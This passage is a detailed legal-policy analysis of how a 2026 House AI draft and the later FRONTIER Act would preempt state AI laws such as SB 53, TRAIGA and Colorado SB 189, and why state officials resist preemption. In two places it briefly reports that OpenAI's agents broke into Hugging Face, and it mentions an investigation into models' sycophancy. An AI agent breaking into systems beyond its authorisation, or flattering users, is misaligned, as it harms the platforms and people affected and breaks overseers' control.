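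Zweifel-Keegan noted that the draft contained no provisions on discrimination or children's safety. This did not surprise him, because Republicans had turned against bias rules and the same House committee was already working on separate bills to protect children. States would have lost whatever power over model development the clause took from them, even if those bills failed.

More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to this mismatch in an open letter. They wrote that the draft would override state laws on any model "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections", as quoted in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Their objection is correct for every subject the clause reached except frontier safety, for which the draft supplied a detailed framework.

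### "Specifically regulating" and the slaughterhouse case

According to Bullock, no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles what it means. He compares it with wording that courts have interpreted. Statutes that preempt state laws "relating to" a subject are among the broadest, because they displace any law that refers to the subject or has a connection with it. The federal act on spam email is at the narrow end, because it displaces a state law only if that law "expressly regulates" commercial email. A judge applying that test looks at whether the state law names the subject and regulates it on its face.

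Bullock places "specifically regulating" between "relating to" and "expressly". A passing connection with AI development would not be enough, but because Congress did not write "expressly", a court would probably look beyond the wording of the state law. Bullock expects a functional test based on what the law does in practice, so a law could regulate development without mentioning it.

His main support is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law requires inspectors to observe animals for disease if they arrive at a slaughterhouse unable to walk. California instead ordered slaughterhouses to kill such animals at once, as JURIST's *Supreme Court rules federal law preempts state slaughterhouse regulation* (2012) explains, and banned the sale of their meat. The Supreme Court unanimously held that federal law preempted the California law.

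The sales ban is the part relevant to AI. The Humane Society, which defended the law, pointed out that the federal act does not normally regulate a slaughterhouse's sales. The U.S. Supreme Court (2012) accepted this but found that the ban still served to regulate how slaughterhouses handled pigs on their premises. Allowing the ban would have let any state control slaughterhouses by forbidding the sale of meat produced in ways it disliked.

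A state could try the same maneuver with AI. If it couldn't require developers to remove certain data before training, it might instead forbid anyone to offer a chatbot trained on that data. That law would regulate offering a product, which the draft leaves to the states. But under *Harris*, a court would probably treat it as a rule about training and strike it down.

The precedent has limits. In *Harris*, the Court said that the meat act's preemption clause "sweeps widely" (quoted in Glenn, Raupp and Cordes's 2026 *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, filed for a pork processor). Bullock concedes that the statutes in his examples are broader than the House draft. The draft also expressly protects state laws on the distribution, offering and use of AI products, and a court would have to give those words some effect. Its statement of purpose refers to state regulation "specifically targeting"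 model development, which suggests a concern with laws aimed at development more than laws that affect it incidentally.

Bullock thinks a law would probably be preempted if it functioned mainly to regulate development, which follows fairly directly from *Harris*. He also thinks a law would probably be preempted if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop models, but *Harris* supports this less directly. California's sales ban dictated how slaughterhouses had to treat certain pigs. A law that requires a chatbot company to achieve some result, but lets the company choose the method, does not dictate how it trains its models, even if training turns out to be the only method that works. A court might accept the comparison, but *Harris* does not require it to.

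### The frontier-only reading

Some commentators read the clause as displacing only the three state frontier laws and any later laws like them. On that reading, the clause would be close to one-to-one preemption, which Bullock would accept.

The list from Trahan's office does not support this reading. It describes the draft as "federalizing" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and as preempting two other California laws. These are AB 2013, the training-data law, and part of SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. Roll Call noted that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. In either case, the state law would stop applying.

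The office defended preempting AB 2013 by arguing that the law burdens start-ups and open-source developers, and that the draft would "concentrate transparency reporting at the frontier level". The federal reports would have to include a model's release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments, among other things, but not its training data. A separate pilot program would produce a template for documenting models and data, but using it would be voluntary. The draft would therefore free the largest companies, as well as the smallest, from California's rule without creating a federal duty to disclose training data.

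SB 942 is an odder entry because a watermark is a feature of what a product generates, so a rule requiring one could easily count as a rule on deployment. If the sponsor's office considers part of SB 942 a rule on development, companies could cite that when they challenge other laws on what AI products generate. The draft offered only voluntary standards for watermarks in return.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a newsletter essay replying to Bullock, makes the best case for a narrow reading. Bullock often omits the word "model", referring to laws regulating "AI development" when the clause covers the development of AI models. Few companies train cutting-edge models, but far more build applications on them. In state laws, an AI "developer" is usually a company that builds a system, such as a hiring tool. Under the federal definitions, much of that work takes place after a model's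 deployment, because someone has already made the underlying model available. On this view, most state AI laws would survive.

The argument is good, and Bullock's article does not answer it. It is strongest when one company trains the model and another builds the product. It is weaker when the same company does both, or when the company building the product fine-tunes the model first, because the draft counts fine-tuning as development. Bullock's critic also concedes that AB 2013 and a California privacy rule, neither of which is a frontier law, arguably regulate model development. Bullock and his critic therefore agree that the clause reached beyond frontier safety, but disagree about how many other laws it would have preempted.

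### Five state laws

**Texas.** Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA), nobody may "develop or deploy" an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The act also bans developing or distributing a system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes, and intentionally developing or distributing one that holds sexual conversations while imitating a child.

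A company can usually comply by not pursuing the forbidden purpose, without changing its training. The exception is someone who fine-tunes a model for that purpose. A person who trained an image model on abuse material would be developing a model under section 121, so Texas might be unable to enforce TRAIGA's ban on developing such a model. It could still enforce the bans on deploying and distributing it once the person released the model. The criminal laws on such material that TRAIGA cites would probably survive too, to the extent they are generally applicable.

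Bullock thinks TRAIGA would almost certainly be preempted. His critic answers that the act regulates systems, not models, and that the Texas attorney general cannot seek a civil penalty over an undeployed system. But that limit applies only to penalties, and the act separately lets the attorney general seek an injunction, so the critic is wrong to conclude that it rules out all enforcement against model development. Still, a court would probably strike down at most the ban on developing certain models, and Texas would lose little of its power to impose penalties.

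**California's training-data law**, AB 2013, is the easiest of the five to comply with and the most likely to be preempted. A company can train as before, as long as it publishes documentation about the data. California could argue that the duty arises when a company offers a system to the public, so the exemption for activities upon deployment covers it. But the law exists to reveal how developers trained their models, and Trahan's office, Bullock and his critic all expect the clause to preempt at least part of it.

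Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189 on May 14, 2026, replacing the AI Act described earlier with a narrower law. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance.

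Most of the duties fall on the business that uses the tool. A lender, for example, must tell applicants that it uses one. If it turns someone down, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days and let the person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review. These rules govern use, so the post-deployment exemption should protect them.

SB 189 requires the tool's developer to give the lender instructions, known limitations and a description of the categories of data used in training. The developer could do this without changing its training. The training-data requirement resembles AB 2013 and might also be preempted, at least where the developer trained a model itself. The other documents mainly concern how to use a finished product. Bullock lists SB 189 as almost certainly preempted, but that is hard to defend for the whole law. A court would more likely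 strike the training-data requirement and leave the rest.

**California's rules on automated decisions** are regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. Section 7153 places requirements on businesses that process personal information to train automated decision tools. The draft would probably preempt it because it applies to what a business does during training, whether or not the business would have to train differently to comply. Rules on how businesses use such tools would probably survive. California could argue that Section 7153 is part of a general privacy law, and Trahan's office said that general privacy laws would survive, but the section's text is specifically about training automated tools.

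Idaho's *Conversational AI Safety Act*, effective July 1, 2027, applies to operators, the companies that offer chatbots to the public. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI if reasonable people might be misled, and must adopt a protocol for making reasonable efforts to refer suicidal users to crisis services. The legislature's *Statement of Purpose* also lists protections for users whom operators know to be minors: a constant disclaimer, parental tools, measures against sexually explicit content, and a ban on game-like features intended to encourage excessive use.

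Bullock is unsure about Idaho's law and others like it, because he thinks companies could realistically meet some of their requirements only through training or fine-tuning. Idaho's law looks unlikely to require either. A company can add a disclaimer to the screen, route users to a hotline and put a filter between the model and the user without changing the model's weights. Many chatbot companies have to work this way because they license their models from someone else. Under the law, a model's developer is also not liable for another company's violations. DLA Piper also expected companion-chatbot laws to survive.

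The table compares the two readings and gives the most likely result for each law.

| State law | Could a company comply without changing training? | Bullock | *A Missing Word* | Most likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas TRAIGA | Yes, unless the purpose of the training is itself illegal | Almost certainly falls | Survives | Bans on deployment and distribution survive; bans on development partly at risk |
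| California AB 2013 | Yes | Almost certainly falls | Training-data parts arguably fall | Falls |
| Colorado SB 189 | Yes | Almost certainly falls | Mostly survives | Mostly survives; training-data item at risk |
| California rules on automated decisions | Yes for rules on use; less clear for section 7153 | Some almost certainly fall | Section 7153 arguably falls | Section 7153 falls; rules on use survive |
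| Idaho chatbot law | Yes, mostly through filters, notices and protocols | Uncertain | Survives | Survives |

### The trouble with separating development from use

The law in the table most likely to be preempted is a state disclosure law, which is vulnerable because its subject is training, even though it doesn't require companies to train differently. The Idaho law is the most likely to survive, though it might lead some companies to change their training. A law on how products behave is vulnerable only if training is the only way to comply and courts accept the second part of Bullock's test. Legislators would have to consider both risks whenever they wrote a bill.

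*How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), a briefing by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), goes much further and argues that the line "breaks down". Only developers have the training data and can change the weights, so in ARI's view only they can fix a model that discriminates or encourages self-harm. To prove bias, a rejected job applicant may also need records of how the developer trained the model, which the employer does not have.

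The point about evidence is strong, and it applies directly to the training-data item in Colorado's law. The point about fixing models is too sweeping, because an employer can stop using a biased tool or have a person review its decisions, and a chatbot company can filter replies. ARI's argument could also backfire in court. ARI calls state laws on the design of children's chatbots "development-level requirements by definition", which is what a company would argue to escape such a law.

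A line of this kind tends to leave strong laws more exposed to preemption than weak ones, because the more a state demands of a product's behavior, the better the company's case that the state is regulating development. A state can safely require a chatbot company to adopt a suicide protocol. But suppose it finds that protocols do not work and instead requires that a chatbot be incapable of encouraging suicide. Filters may not be reliable enough to meet that standard, and the company will argue that it can comply only by retraining the model.

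The answer could also differ between companies under the same law. A small company that licenses a model can comply only by adding filters or changing the interface, so for that company the law clearly concerns deployment. OpenAI trains its own models and may find retraining the most effective way to comply. Companies also keep fine-tuning their models after release, and the draft treats each fine-tuned version as a new model with its own period of development. A state order to correct a chatbot already in use could therefore look like regulation of the next version's training.

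Courts could settle some of this, but a lawsuit and its appeals might last most of the three years. A state with a small legal budget might not enforce a law that the courts would eventually have upheld.

Congress could have avoided most of these problems by limiting section 121 to state laws on catastrophic risk. None of the five laws in the table concerns that subject, so all of them would have survived. Judges also would not have had to draw a line between training and use.

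## How much state law would the FRONTIER Act displace?

The FRONTIER Act would displace most of what the three state frontier laws require, and little else. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party. According to *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026), they drew on feedback from critics who called the June draft's preemption clause overly broad. They kept the draft's "frontier-oversight core", as the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it, and dropped its sections on schools, labor data and much else. They also replaced the draft's ban on state laws about model development with one limited to three subjects. The new ban has no time limit, whereas the old one would have expired after three years.

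### Who would have to do what

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and a frontier model (over 10^26 computing operations) much as California's SB 53 does. It sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
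|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it; report regularly on risks from internal use; register with the Commerce Department |
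| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period | Hire a federally licensed auditor to judge whether safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The spending test is new. The state laws and the June draft identify large developers only by annual revenue above $500 million, which misses a lab that raises billions from investors but sells little. Under the bill, a lab with $60 million in sales over three years would count as large if it had spent $1 billion on AI in that time. A lab with no sales would still escape the upper tiers, however much it spent, because a company has to meet both the sales and spending tests.

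The June draft would have required every large developer to hire a licensed auditor to judge its safeguards, but the bill requires this only of the top tier. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the auditor then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is enough. A company that skips these steps or misrepresents its response could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. But a company that completes every step and still leaves its safeguards inadequate faces no clear penalty, a weakness Bullock also found in the June draft.

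In an emergency, however, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also act without a referral. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. By default, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones could lead to prison.

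This procedure would be the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that in practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, and criticized the lack of due process. The bill would provide some due process, but the rule making this procedure exclusive binds only federal officials and does not mention states.

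### What state attorneys general could do

The bill largely keeps the enforcement role that the June draft gave state attorneys general. Those who opted in would receive companies' incident reports, companies' summaries of risk from internal use, and the licensed auditors' assessments. They could sue for penalties and for court orders requiring compliance, and could ask the Commerce Department to review redactions they considered excessive. Only the US Attorney General could enforce an emergency order.

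The Justice Department's lawsuits would take priority over the states'. If it sued a company first, no state could sue over the same violation while the case was pending. If a state sued first, a later federal suit would put the state's case on hold, and the state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might therefore end a stronger state case.

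The rulemaking section has a smaller problem. State attorneys general cannot sue unless they opt in, and they opt in under regulations that the Commerce Department "may" write but does not have to. If the department never wrote them, a state would have to persuade a court that it could opt in anyway.

### The preemption clause

Section 9 would stop states and local governments from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

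- what a developer discloses about catastrophic risk, including how it manages the risk, what its tests found, and facts about a model's training or abilities that bear on the risk
- outside audits and assessments of how a developer handles catastrophic risk, including any license or certificate that a state might require before release
- a developer's reports to government about safety incidents

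The FRONTIER Act would exempt four kinds of state law from preemption. States could still enforce generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. They could regulate how businesses and individuals deploy and use AI, as long as the rules put no substantive obligations on developers over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. They could pass laws specifically to protect minors from harm caused by the use of AI. And they could set rules for how state governments buy and use AI.

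A state would need an exemption only if its law fell within one of the three areas. A law on discrimination or consumer fraud would therefore not usually raise the question of where development ends and deployment begins, which caused so much trouble under the June clause.

The clause covers far more companies than the federal duties do, because it defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model, except a company that only deploys one. This breadth matters less than it did in June because the subjects it covers are so narrow and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models. A state could probably still require safety disclosures about a specialized biology model trained with less computing power than a frontier model, even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

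The word "new" is one of two drafting choices that could cause trouble. California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new, since companies already have them, and that the clause blocks only later laws. A company would reply that the ban on enforcing state laws covers existing ones. It would cite the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The company would probably win, although a sponsor's summary carries limited weight in court.

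The other is in the third area, incident reporting. The first two areas are tied to catastrophic risk throughout, but the third starts with "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no such limit. Suppose a state required chatbot companies to notify a regulator whenever a chatbot encouraged an adult to commit suicide. A company that trained its own chatbot could call this a safety incident involving an AI model. The state could reply that the heading refers to "frontier AI", that the examples include stolen model weights and loss of control, and that the next item covers "other events" with a bearing on catastrophic harm, which implies that the incidents before it also bear on such harm. The state's reading is better, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the word "catastrophic".

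### The same state laws under both clauses

The table takes the state laws from the previous section, together with the three frontier laws, and compares the most likely results.

| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Falls | Mostly falls; whistleblower protection probably survives |
| New York RAISE Act | Falls | Falls |
| Illinois SB 315 | Falls | Mostly falls; whistleblower protection probably survives |
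| California AB 2013 (training data) | Falls | Survives |
| California SB 942 (watermarks) | Partly falls, according to Trahan's office | Survives |
| California section 7153 (training of automated decision tools) | Falls | Survives |
| Texas TRAIGA | Bans on development partly at risk | Survives |
| Colorado SB 189 | Mostly survives; training-data item at risk | Survives |
| Idaho chatbot law | Survives | Survives |

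AB 2013 is the clearest example of the difference. The June clause would probably have preempted it because the law is about training. The new clause covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk. A company could argue that a list of training data helps outsiders judge whether a model contains too much information about pathogens, but that argument is weak because AB 2013 doesn't require the list for that purpose. The training-data item in Colorado's SB 189 survives for the same reason.

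Texas's ban on developing a model to produce child sexual abuse material is not about disclosure, audits or incident reports, so it falls outside the clause. Even if the clause did cover the ban, the exemption for minors would protect it.

The sponsors now describe the clause more narrowly too. Their July summary lists only the three frontier laws as examples and no longer mentions AB 2013 or SB 942. Public Knowledge, a technology and consumer policy group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause, according to Capitol Releases.

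The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois probably survive because the clause covers disclosures by a developer, not by its employees. These state rules matter more now than in June because the sponsors have since dropped the draft's whistleblower section. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Bullock thinks the dropped section was not worth much because it protected only people who reported a breach of federal law, and a company can create a serious danger without breaking any law. California protects staff who disclose serious dangers even if no law was broken. Employees in states without such a law would get no whistleblower protection from the bill.

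### Three hard cases

**Chatbots and minors.** Suppose California required only AI developers with more than $5 billion in revenue to make their chatbots incapable of encouraging self-harm by minors. Under the June clause, a company could have argued that it could comply only by retraining its models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the law would survive even if that were true. It is outside the three areas, and the exemption for minors expressly covers content that promotes self-harm, age checks and parental controls. Unlike the exemption for deployment and use, the exemption for minors doesn't require a law to leave model development alone. The law would also survive even though it applies only to the largest developers. Those developers could still challenge it on free-speech grounds, as they can now.

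**Liability.** California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers liable for some harms, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists among the bill's most controversial provisions. A state could probably pass a similar rule under the FRONTIER Act, because making a company pay for a catastrophe is not a disclosure, audit or reporting requirement. The rule would not qualify for the Act's exemption for general laws, because it would target AI developers, but it would not need the exemption.

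Ordinary negligence claims should survive too, although the bill, unlike the June draft, doesn't mention common-law remedies. LawAI, the institute that published Bullock's commentaries, finds very little agreement among experts about what "generally applicable" means, except that such a law does not single out AI. The bill helps by specifying that these laws "do not target artificial intelligence developers". The hardest cases would be claims that a company should have warned the public about a catastrophic danger that injured someone. The company would answer that a duty to warn is a duty to disclose. A judge should reject the company's argument in an ordinary negligence case, because negligence law applies to everyone, but a new state statute requiring AI developers to give such warnings would probably be preempted.

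The bill keeps the June draft's immunity for licensed auditors, and states could not override it. The one exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A business that lost only property could not sue the auditor. Developers would get no immunity, nor would the outside auditors who check large developers' compliance each year.

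Under the FRONTIER Act, a state could not require monthly audits or incident reports within 12 hours. It also could not require developers to get a license for catastrophic-risk reasons before releasing a model. A state that wanted these stricter rules would have to persuade Congress or the Commerce Department to adopt them.

Read literally, section 9 would not displace state rules that directly govern conduct. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. On that reading, New York could pass the ban again, because it is not a requirement for disclosure, audits or incident reports. A state could then forbid a company to release a model but could not require more information in its safety report, which is surely not what the companies seeking a national standard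 want.

A company challenging the ban could note that the exemption for deployment and use disappears when a state regulates development or release, and argue that Congress therefore meant to keep those subjects for itself. That argument is weak, because limiting an exemption doesn't prohibit states from regulating what falls outside it. A stronger argument would rely on the auditing area, which covers any outside evaluation of whether a developer meets a requirement to reduce catastrophic risk. If New York set up an agency to inspect models before release, the inspections could count as such an evaluation. It would be harder to argue that a plain ban enforced by the state in court does.

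Implied preemption, which can reach state laws outside an express clause, is the more serious threat. A company could cite the *Geier* car-safety case and argue that a state ban would upset the FRONTIER Act's arrangement, in which developers make release decisions under auditors' oversight, with the Secretary of Commerce's emergency power as a backstop. The four exemptions would not rule out this argument, because they limit only the effect of "this section", not of the rest of the act.

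New York would answer that Congress carefully listed three subjects and left this one off. It could also cite the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), which describes a uniform standard only for "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk." Either side could win. If Congress wants states to keep this power, it could add a sentence limiting the act's preemption to what section 9 expressly provides.

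### Is it one-to-one preemption?

In the subjects of the state laws it would displace, the FRONTIER Act almost exactly matches the exchange that Bullock called "a very reasonable compromise," which covered laws on catastrophic-risk auditing, transparency and incident reporting. It is also the first of the federal texts since 2025 to displace frontier-safety laws while leaving the other groups of state law essentially intact.

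The match is looser company by company, because some companies could lose a state duty without getting an equivalent federal one. California requires a company that has trained a frontier model and earns $600 million a year to publish and follow a safety framework. If that company has spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years, the bill would put it in the lowest tier, with no framework to publish, and California could not make it publish one. Few companies are likely to fit that description now. But the Commerce Department could raise the revenue and spending thresholds, though not lower them, and each increase could free more companies from federal duties without giving the states their power back. The department would have to keep the thresholds low enough to cover developers who pose catastrophic risk, but it would judge for itself whether they were low enough.

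Raising the computing threshold would displace less state law. Models below the new threshold would no longer count as frontier models, so states could again require disclosures and audits for them.

The bill would also leave a gap between the end of state rules and the start of most federal duties. It does not delay preemption, so states would lose their rules on enactment. Of the main federal duties, only the report that accompanies a new model would apply at once. The department would have up to 180 days to set up a system for incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first compliance audits. The very large developers would not need a licensed auditor until a year after the department had licensed one with room for new clients, and the bill sets no deadline for that licensing. The June draft had a similar gap. Congress could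 close the gap by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal counterpart takes effect.

Permanence is probably the larger drawback. In June, Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office defended the three-year limit by saying it would force Congress "to remain engaged on this issue". The FRONTIER Act drops the limit for both preemption and the federal duties, so at least states would no longer be giving up three years of lawmaking for two years of frameworks. Bullock's main worry about the June clause was its effect on laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks became harder to deny. The FRONTIER Act would let states pass many of those laws, but on disclosure, audits and incident reports they would depend on federal officials to keep up with the risks. The Commerce Department would have to review its minimum requirements for frameworks every year and could tighten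 them without a new act of Congress, but a later administration could use the same power to loosen them.

### Status in Congress

The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the day it was introduced, and also to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. On September 16, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Trahan, Obernolte and eight other members wrote to House leaders to demand immediate action on AI. In the letter, quoted in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), they pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already sent to the full House, which did not yet include the FRONTIER Act.

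## Why do state attorneys general and governors resist preemption?

Most of the attorneys general and governors who have opposed preemption want to keep their power to protect consumers and children, and frontier-only preemption would preserve most of that power. But it would not satisfy all of them. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general, nearly all Democrats, asked Congress for a frontier AI law that preempts no state law. The governors' national association has been more flexible, asking for federal rules on national risks and state rules on the rest.

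### What the attorneys general have asked for

An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, elected in most states, who sues companies that deceive or injure the public, often together with other states. In May 2025, forty attorneys general, including Republicans from Ohio, Tennessee and Utah, wrote to Congress to oppose the House moratorium. KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general* reported that they called it irresponsible to impose a broad ban on state action while Congress itself failed to act.

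In November 2025, when Republican leaders were considering putting preemption in the defense bill, 36 attorneys general signed a second letter. Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* counts 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three independents from US territories among them. They warned of scams, chatbots that feed delusions, and AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways," according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025).

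The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* also lists the kinds of state law the signers wanted to keep, including laws on explicit deepfakes, deception of voters and consumers, rent-setting software, spam calls, disclosure that a customer is dealing with AI, and opt-outs from automated decisions. The list does not include frontier safety, although SB 53 was already law and California's attorney general had also signed. The signers urged Congress to work with the states on federal regulation instead of imposing a blanket ban.

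Two attorneys general wrote their own letters that month and disagreed about what such a federal law should do. Rob Bonta of California, a Democrat, listed SB 53 among the laws at risk and asked that any federal law be "a floor, not a ceiling" (California Attorney General, 2025). Phil Weiser of Colorado, also a Democrat, did not sign the joint letter. He wrote in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE* that a robust federal law could appropriately preempt state rules in most areas, as long as state attorneys general could enforce it. He had taken the same position on data privacy in 2019.

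The September 2026 letter is the most direct evidence on frontier-only preemption. Attorneys general from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa sent it after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), they asked for expert-led federal oversight of safety testing, government-led incident responses with public findings, and international cooperation to pace AI and prevent harmful superintelligence. They also insisted that a federal law preempt no state laws and give state officials full authority to enforce the federal rules.

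They had the frontier laws in mind, since they cited the laws of California, New York and Illinois (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*). The FRONTIER Act, which the House had received two months earlier, would fail their test because it would displace most of those three laws. State attorneys general could sue under it, but their cases would have to give way to the Justice Department's.

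Colorado signed this letter too, which is hard to reconcile with Weiser's earlier willingness to accept preemption. He may have changed his mind, or he may have accepted one demand he did not support in order to advance the others. A joint letter is also an opening position, and some of the 26 might settle for less if Congress offered a strong enough federal law, but none has publicly offered to give up the frontier laws.

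| Joint letter | Signers | Occasion | Position on preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 40 | House moratorium | Against a broad ban while Congress had not acted |
| November 2025 | 36, including 11 Republicans | Possible moratorium in the defense bill | Against a blanket ban; willing to work on federal rules |
| February 2026 | 40 | Rival House and Senate versions of the Kids Online Safety Act | Against the House version, which had broad preemption |
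| May 2026 | 44 | KIDS Act, a House bill on children's online safety | Against; federal law should add to state authority |
| September 2026 | 26, including one Republican | Break-in at Hugging Face | Against any preemption; states should enforce federal rules |

None of the eleven Republicans who signed the November 2025 letter signed the September 2026 one, whose only Republican signatory was Gentner Drummond of Oklahoma. Their absence does not mean that they would accept frontier-only preemption. They may have disliked something else in the later letter, such as its call for international cooperation, or the fact that New York's Letitia James, a Democrat, led the effort. But Republican attorneys general have signed in large numbers only against broad preemption.

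Far more Republican attorneys general oppose preemption when children's safety is at stake. The May 2026 letter, described in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition Opposes KIDS Act*, had signers from Alabama, Georgia, Missouri, Nebraska and other Republican states that had not signed the November letter. The signers objected that the KIDS Act would displace state laws on several subjects, including AI chatbots, according to the Islands' Sounder (2026), a local newspaper in Washington State.

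A federal substitute is not enough by itself to win these officials over. Unlike the moratorium, the KIDS Act came with federal rules, but they thought those rules too weak, partly because they lacked a comprehensive duty of care, a general obligation on platforms to protect young users from harm. They preferred the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act, which is meant to preserve state enforcement. Forty of them had already made that choice in February, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of Attorneys General Urges Congress* (2026). One was Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti, a Republican, whose office complained of the House version's "expansive preemption language" in *Attorney General Skrmetti Urges Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

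### Governors and legislators

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders in late June 2025 to take the moratorium out of the budget bill. They defended state AI rules mainly as consumer protection. Several Republican governors had signed such rules themselves, including Bill Lee of Tennessee, who signed the ELVIS Act, and Greg Abbott of Texas, who signed TRAIGA days before the Senate voted. Democrats Gavin Newsom of California and Kathy Hochul of New York signed the first two frontier laws.

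Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, has been one of the loudest critics of preemption. In November 2025 he called taking AI regulation away from the states "a subsidy to Big Tech" and said it would prevent them from addressing censorship of political speech, apps that prey on children, theft of intellectual property, and data centers' demands for power and water. Frontier-only preemption would not cover any of these issues. The Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* reports that he later attacked the White House again.

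Jared Polis of Colorado is an exception among the governors who have signed AI laws. When he signed Colorado's original AI Act in 2024, he urged Congress to preempt such laws with a single national approach.

The governors' most recent joint position divides responsibility much as frontier-only preemption would. In November 2026 the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, called for a federal framework for national risks while states protect consumers, workers and children (Stanciuc 2026, *'Humans must stay in control'*). A catastrophe caused by a frontier model is clearly a national risk. But asking for a federal framework is different from agreeing to give up state laws on the same subject. A federal floor would also fit the governors' position, and it would leave SB 53 and the Illinois audit requirement in force.

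More than 200 state legislators from both parties also signed the June 2026 letter to Congress against the House draft. They included Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, and Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law. Yet their examples of laws the draft would displace concerned copyrighted training material, child abuse content, discrimination and privacy, as Route Fifty reported. The FRONTIER Act would leave laws on all four subjects in place. The legislators also predicted that the industry would "weaponize" the House draft's preemption clause in court against laws it was never meant to reach. The FRONTIER Act's narrower wording makes that harder, though companies could still argue over its loose phrase on incident reporting.

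### Would frontier-only preemption meet their objections?

Attorneys general care most about their power to sue, and they are already using it on AI companies. In June 2026 a group of them subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on advertising, user retention, health data, its treatment of minors and seniors, and its models' sycophancy, or tendency to flatter users (Goddard 2026, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quoting the Wall Street Journal). Most of these matters fall under ordinary consumer-protection law, so a frontier-only clause that exempts generally applicable laws would not stop such an investigation.

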